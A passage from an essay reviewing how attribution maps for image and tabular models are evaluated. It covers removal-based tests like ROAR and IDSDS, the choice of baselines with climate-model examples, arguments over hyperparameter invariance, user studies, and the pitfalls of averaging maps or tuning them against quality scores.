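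That alone does not prove the tests are at fault, because a blur also averages out random errors. A blurred map can therefore contain less information and still rank regions more accurately. The control experiment is stronger evidence. On photographs of 200 bird species, the researchers removed half of each image without using any map and retrained the network. It reached 71 per cent accuracy when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle. Both removals were random and did not depend on the network, but the rectangle would score far better on ROAR.

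This matters for choosing hyperparameters because many settings mainly make a map smoother: larger patches, larger superpixels, more SmoothGrad samples or a higher smoothness penalty. Tuning them by ROAR or ROAD may therefore favour smoothness. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation, a measure of their roughness, next to the score. Across unblurred maps, this measure accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Smoothness may also explain part of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects.

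### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both the leak and the strange images by deleting only one patch at a time. They fine-tune the network on ImageNet, with one random patch deleted from half of the training images. They then divide each test image into 16 patches, delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the logit. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the Spearman correlation between these drops and the sum of the map's values in each patch, averaged over the images.

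Because the deleted patch is random, it cannot reveal the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used to test every method. That network also stays close to the original ResNet-50. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and another network, VGG-16. The choice of replacement barely affected the rankings. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with noise, the ranking of 23 methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for a flat colour. With blur, the correlation was 0.96. Without fine-tuning, the correlation with the standard ranking was 0.89, so fine-tuning on the replacement made a moderate difference.

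Matching the baseline to the test's replacement did not always help. Integrated Gradients did better with a noise baseline than with a flat one, although the test used the flat colour. On a linear classifier the matching baseline would have been perfect, so this result is a reason not to take the linear propositions too literally.

IDSDS defines importance narrowly, as the effect of deleting one patch, so occlusion with the same patches would score a perfect 1 by definition. If a classifier needs only one of a dog's two ears, deleting either ear changes nothing, and IDSDS would give a Shapley map a lower score for crediting them. IDSDS also can't measure detail inside a patch. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well.

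The best of the methods that work on any network scored only 0.25 on the ResNet-50. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small areas of the image, scored 0.80 with its built-in maps. Deleting a patch in this kind of network removes little more than that patch's own contribution, so a test based on single deletions suits such networks unusually well.

### Synthetic ground truth

Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, so they knew in advance that only 4 were informative. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which places those 4 last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they used ROAR, which retrains the model after features are removed, accuracy stayed level until the informative features were removed.

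FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, lets researchers delete a beak or a wing to find out which parts a network needs. According to Hesse and colleagues, the networks are trained on such incomplete birds, and the deletions do not reveal the class. But in their comparison, Integrated Gradients did best with a black baseline on FunnyBirds and with a noise baseline on ImageNet. The best setting on synthetic images may therefore be wrong for photographs. Knowing which features are informative also does not establish which ones a trained network uses. AttributionLab solves this problem by setting the network's weights by hand.

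| Test | What it fixes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | the network has learned the replacement | a new network needs the same evidence, and the mask does not reveal the class |
| ROAD | the mask is harder to see, and no retraining is needed | averages of neighbouring pixels remove the information |
| IDSDS | the network has learned the replacement, and the mask cannot reveal the class | the effect of deleting one patch is its true importance |
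| Synthetic images | the relevant parts are known or easy to test | results carry over to photographs |

### Should Integrated Gradients be smoothed?

These assumptions can change whether combining Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad seems to help. The combination did worse than Integrated Gradients alone in ROAR and in IDSDS. Using SRG, Blücher and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.23 to 0.12 but raised that of the plain gradient from 0.25 to 0.30. In Rong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with the neighbour-average replacement, smoothed Integrated Gradients beat the ordinary version whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. With a flat colour, the smoothed version ranked last of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first, and best when the least important were.

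Results also conflicted for squaring the gradients before averaging, which produced some of the best maps in ROAR but did worse than Integrated Gradients alone on CIFAR-10 with the neighbour-average replacement. The networks and datasets differed too, so the tests may not be the only cause. SmoothGrad's settings could also contribute. Hooker and colleagues averaged only 15 noisy copies per map, while Smilkov and colleagues saw the maps settle at about 50, so part of SmoothGrad's poor result in ROAR may be random error.

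## Should a good map stay the same when settings change?

Bansal and colleagues argue that it should. In their view, an explanation must be reproducible and "invariant to arbitrary hyperparameter choices", and they propose rating attribution methods by how sensitive they are to their settings. They do not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. A faithful map depends only on the model and the input.
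2. The settings are arbitrary, because neither the model nor the input determines them.
3. Any variation between settings is therefore error.

If the first premise is true, each prediction has exactly one faithful map, so at most one of the twelve match-stick maps can be right, and if the second premise is also true, nobody can tell which one.

### A score needs something to compare with

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) tests the first premise on a linear model. The obvious score for input $i$ is $w_i x_i$, but that assumes a baseline of zeros. As with the replacements in the two-region classifier, every other baseline gives a different correct map. The model and input therefore don't determine the map, even when we know everything about both.

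They then trained a small neural network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network uses a map of one year's temperatures to estimate the global average without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. It estimated 15.4 °C for a simulated 2022, and they explained this estimate relative to four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Sum of the scores | Regions that stand out |
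|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | mostly land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave almost identical maps for the same baseline, so the differences between maps come from the choice of baseline. For example, the Himalayas matter a great deal when explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but little when explaining why the planet is not at 0 °C.

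The four maps are not equally informative, though. Mamalakis and colleagues take the first as a sign that the network has learned how heat stored in the tropics keeps the planet warm. But its baseline is a planet at 0 °C, which the network had never seen, and a region's score grows with its distance from that temperature. The tropics are hot and Antarctica is very cold, so the map may mostly reproduce the temperatures.

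Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared attribution maps with references calculated from known equations. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour. From the equations they calculated three references: how the forecast responds to a small change in the input, that response multiplied by the input, and how much each input contributes along a path from a baseline. Each family of attribution methods came closest to its own reference. The references describe the physics and not the network, so a perfect match was unlikely. But we would expect this pattern if the methods measure different things, rather than the same thing with different amounts of error.

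*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), an older comparison of six methods on tables, text and images, also fits this. On tables, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes, and the second pair measures contributions relative to a reference. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP used the same superpixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, though random error in SmoothGrad may partly explain the low value.

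Mamalakis and colleagues make an exception for classifiers. They argue that the classes already supply the comparison, so one uninformative baseline should be enough. That would work only if all uninformative baselines gave the same map, and the black ball example showed that they don't. The classes also don't determine which comparison to make. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may matter to why the animal is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat.

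So the first premise needs a third ingredient. A faithful map is $a^*(f, x, q)$, where $q$ is the question: which output to explain, compared with what, and in which units. If two maps have questions $q_1$ and $q_2$ and errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, they differ by

$$a_1 - a_2 = \bigl[a^*(f,x,q_1) - a^*(f,x,q_2)\bigr] + (e_1 - e_2).$$

Only the last bracketed term in the difference is error, although people who argue for invariance count the whole difference. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of explanations of networks' internal workings, makes the same distinction. Explanations with different goals can coexist, so the researchers fixed the goal before they looked for conflicts.

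### Some settings have reasons behind them

The second premise is also too broad, because some choices aren't arbitrary even though neither the model nor the input determines them. A climate scientist who wants to explain warming since the nineteenth century has a reason to choose the 1850–1880 baseline. Text boxes suit scanned pages because they follow the units people read. In a radar image, a very dark fill is a bad way to hide land because it looks like water.

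A reason for choosing a setting usually narrows the options without leaving only one. Someone who wants to know what happens when a region is missing may have no reason to prefer one shade of grey to another. If both shades are supposed to stand for "missing", the map should not depend much on which one the user picks. Yet LIME's maps of the ResNet-50 changed a lot when Jain and colleagues changed the replacement colour. Few people want to know how a network responds to red holes in particular, so treating each colour as a separate question does little to justify these differences.

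### Invariance does not make a map good

A map can stay the same when settings change and still explain nothing. A method that ignored the model and the photograph and always returned a bright circle in the centre would get a perfect score for invariance. The plain gradient also gets a perfect score, because it has no settings to change, even though its maps are speckled. Bansal and colleagues themselves call for weighing methods without hyperparameters against methods that have them. Subhash and colleagues also treat robustness (in their case, to changes in the input) and faithfulness as separate properties.

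Rating methods by invariance would also favor methods that hide a choice from the user. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the baseline at zero, while Integrated Gradients lets the user choose one. For a linear model without a constant term, the two methods give the same map when the user chooses zero. Gradient times input would still look more robust, but only because users cannot change its baseline.

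### Where the argument holds

Defenders of invariance can fairly reply that, although different questions may need different maps, users seldom learn which question a default setting implies. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline, and that some methods set it without the user's knowledge. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives an example from tabular data. By default, LIME sorts continuous numbers into ranges before explaining a prediction, so the scores may describe a range of incomes when the user thinks they describe income.

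*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher does not state the baseline, or presents the map as the one true explanation. Otherwise, it considers the dependence correct behaviour. This rule seems too lenient to me, because a clearly stated baseline can still be a bad one. The survey itself says that a baseline of zeros is almost always wrong for images.

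Random seeds and sample counts are a simpler case because they are not part of the question a map is meant to answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) names the variation that appears when the same method is rerun on the same query, and distinguishes it from disagreement between methods. However, its reruns can include retraining the model, in which case some of the variation comes from a real change in what is being explained.

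| Kind of setting | Examples | Is variation an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | seed, number of masks, noisy copies or steps | yes |
| Question | replacement, segments, baseline, noise level | only between settings that should express the same question |
| Optimisation | iterations, learning rate, starting mask | yes, unless several answers are equally good |
| Regularisation | sparsity and smoothness penalties | not where the penalty defines what counts as an answer |

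Telling these apart takes extra runs. Suppose LIME gives a segment 0.05 with a grey replacement and 0.02 with blur. With 1,000 masks, as in the earlier example, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.018, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be noise. With 16,000 masks the standard error falls to about 0.004, and if the gap remains, the replacement caused it.

### What people do when explanations conflict

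Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one thought raw values were not comparable between methods.

In a separate survey, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was offered, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third said that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work.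 Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper reports that 86 per cent had no principled method, which is 12 of these 14 people.

Choosing settings by intuition is the most worrying of these habits. People often make attribution maps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as the identification codes on scanned documents. A map that reveals this will look wrong to anyone who expects the network to use the text.

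Recent user studies suggest that more explanations do not necessarily lead to better judgment. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants saw one explanation based on a claim's content and another based on social information. When the two conflicted, most participants leaned towards one of them, and a few became less confident. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software experts rated LIME and SHAP. LIME scored higher for trustworthiness (3.4 to 3.1) and SHAP for informativeness (3.5 to 3.3), but these scores measure the experts' preferences, not whether the explanations were correct. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied how much extra material, such as histograms and profiles of similar candidates, came with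 an explanation, and found that such material led people to support discriminatory models without good reason.

None of these studies varied the settings of a single attribution method. People may react differently to two LIME maps with different segments than to a LIME map and a SHAP map shown side by side.

### Reporting settings and showing several maps

The easiest response is to publish the settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist that includes the output explained, the units that receive scores, the baseline, the sampling design, the seeds and any processing of the map for display. One of its examples reports Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, and states that the result is within 1 per cent of a run with 2,000 steps.

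The list of settings should include how the data were prepared. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, changing how the input numbers were represented moved a standard measure of the model's accuracy by at most 0.004, but most individual explanations changed by more than the explainer's noise. Higgs and colleagues point out that if the inputs are deviations from the average climate, a baseline of zero means the average climate, not 0 °C.

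A complete list of settings lets another researcher reproduce a map, but a doctor may not understand the list. "Sliding patch, 29 pixels, grey" is more useful to a doctor when written as "how much the probability falls when a grey square of this size covers each spot".

Another response is to show maps made with several settings or methods. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that anyone who claims a model's explanations are stable must use several methods or name the one they used. For each of three chest X-ray networks, they compared maps from two stages of training. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's maps overlapped most (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led by 0.690 to 0.643. A developer could therefore make a model look more stable by reporting only the method that favors it.

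Their other figures suggest that a claim about stability needs to name the measure as well as the method. Overlap counts only the area above a cut-off. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable of the three networks by overlap but the least stable by the correlation between its earlier and later maps (0.220, against 0.368 and 0.403).

Maps that agree can still share a mistake, as Schlegel and Hänsch also warn. *Feature salience* (2026) found that attribution methods largely agreed with one another, but that their scores reflected how much a feature stood out more than how useful it was for the task. In one experiment, watermarks raised the scores, but when the researchers inverted the colour encoding so that the watermarks had low pixel values, most methods gave lower scores. A shared baseline of zero would explain this, because it gives little credit to pixels with values near zero.

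When two maps disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests first checking that both explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines and replacements, and then measuring the random error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a disagreement about the model.

### Averaging

Averaging works well for maps that differ only in random error. The average of four LIME runs with 1,000 masks each is about as precise as one run with 4,000. *MESD* (2026) combines different methods, such as SHAP and LIME, in a weighted average meant to even out their inconsistencies. The weights are themselves settings that the user has to choose or optimise.

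Maps that address different questions are another matter. Here are the scores for the two-region linear classifier from the discussion of replacements, with $w = (2, 1)$ and $x = (0.5, 0.9)$:

| Map | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with black | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Compared with white | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0.4 |

Region 1 has the strongest score in both maps but disappears from their average, so the average is wrong about the comparisons with both black and white. It happens to equal the map for mid-grey, but with a non-linear network it may not correspond to any single replacement. Averaging the climate maps for 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 would cause the same problem. The scores would add up to −0.65 °C, which is not the difference between 2022 and either period, and the Himalayas' scores would partly cancel out although the region stands out in both maps.

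*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages explanations from three different models and presents the average's penalty on strong sign conflicts as an advantage. That makes sense if one of the signs is a mistake, but both signs in the table are correct.

Even with a fixed question, averaging can fail when there are several good answers. If the classifier needs only one of a dog's two ears, one search for a preservation mask may keep the left ear and another the right. Their average shows both ears at half visibility. With the smooth version of this classifier, $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, each original mask scores 1 but the average scores only 0.75, for the same total visibility. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a similar risk when averaging over models trained with different settings, where the result may be an explanation that none of the models supports. The average may also represent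 just one of the settings, depending on which ones the researcher included. For example, averaging maps from three grey fills and one blur would mostly reflect the grey fills.

A more drastic proposal, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model itself so that different explainers agree. That may be reasonable for a model still in development, but it cannot be used to explain a model already in use. Agreement produced by training is also poor evidence that the explanations are right.

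### Tuning against a quality score

Tuning the settings to get the best quality score looks more objective. The trouble is that the score has settings of its own, and people can choose those to favour a method. A measure called infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes, shows how circular this can become. It tests how well the map $a$ predicts the drop in output after a random change $I$ to the input:

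$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top a - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

For any given distribution of changes, a formula gives the map with the lowest infidelity, so choosing the distribution determines the map. Suppose a classifier's output falls by 1 once a white pixel darkens by at least 0.4, and the test always darkens that pixel by the same amount.

| Darkening in the test | Drop in output | Best score for the pixel |
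|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each score has a perfect infidelity of 0 in its own test, and tuning can't tell us which test to use.

Tuning is less circular when maps are checked against an independent reference. For estimation settings, that reference can be a much longer run, which requires no quality score. For the other settings, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the map ranks it near the top. Settings that work for planted words may still fail for a subtler shortcut.

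### Choosing settings for the task

The remaining option is to choose settings based on what the user needs to know, as Higgs and colleagues recommend for baselines. The same reasoning applies to other settings. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who will act on the listed features and needs every one of them to matter, with a scientist looking for new leads, who can weed out false ones but doesn't want to miss any. With a learned mask, a high sparsity weight would suit the applicant, while a low one would suit the scientist.

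Default settings often do not fit the task. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), clinicians complained that saliency maps for a muscle disease were too broad and generic, and five of the seven said they fully distrusted the model. Smaller segments might give them the anatomical detail they wanted, but would require more masks and weaken each segment's score.

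It is safer to derive the settings from the clinical question before anyone has seen a map, and to keep them even if the map is surprising. Adjusting them until the clinicians were satisfied would be a mistake, because that would be choosing by intuition again, and the clinicians could come to trust a map that was no more faithful.
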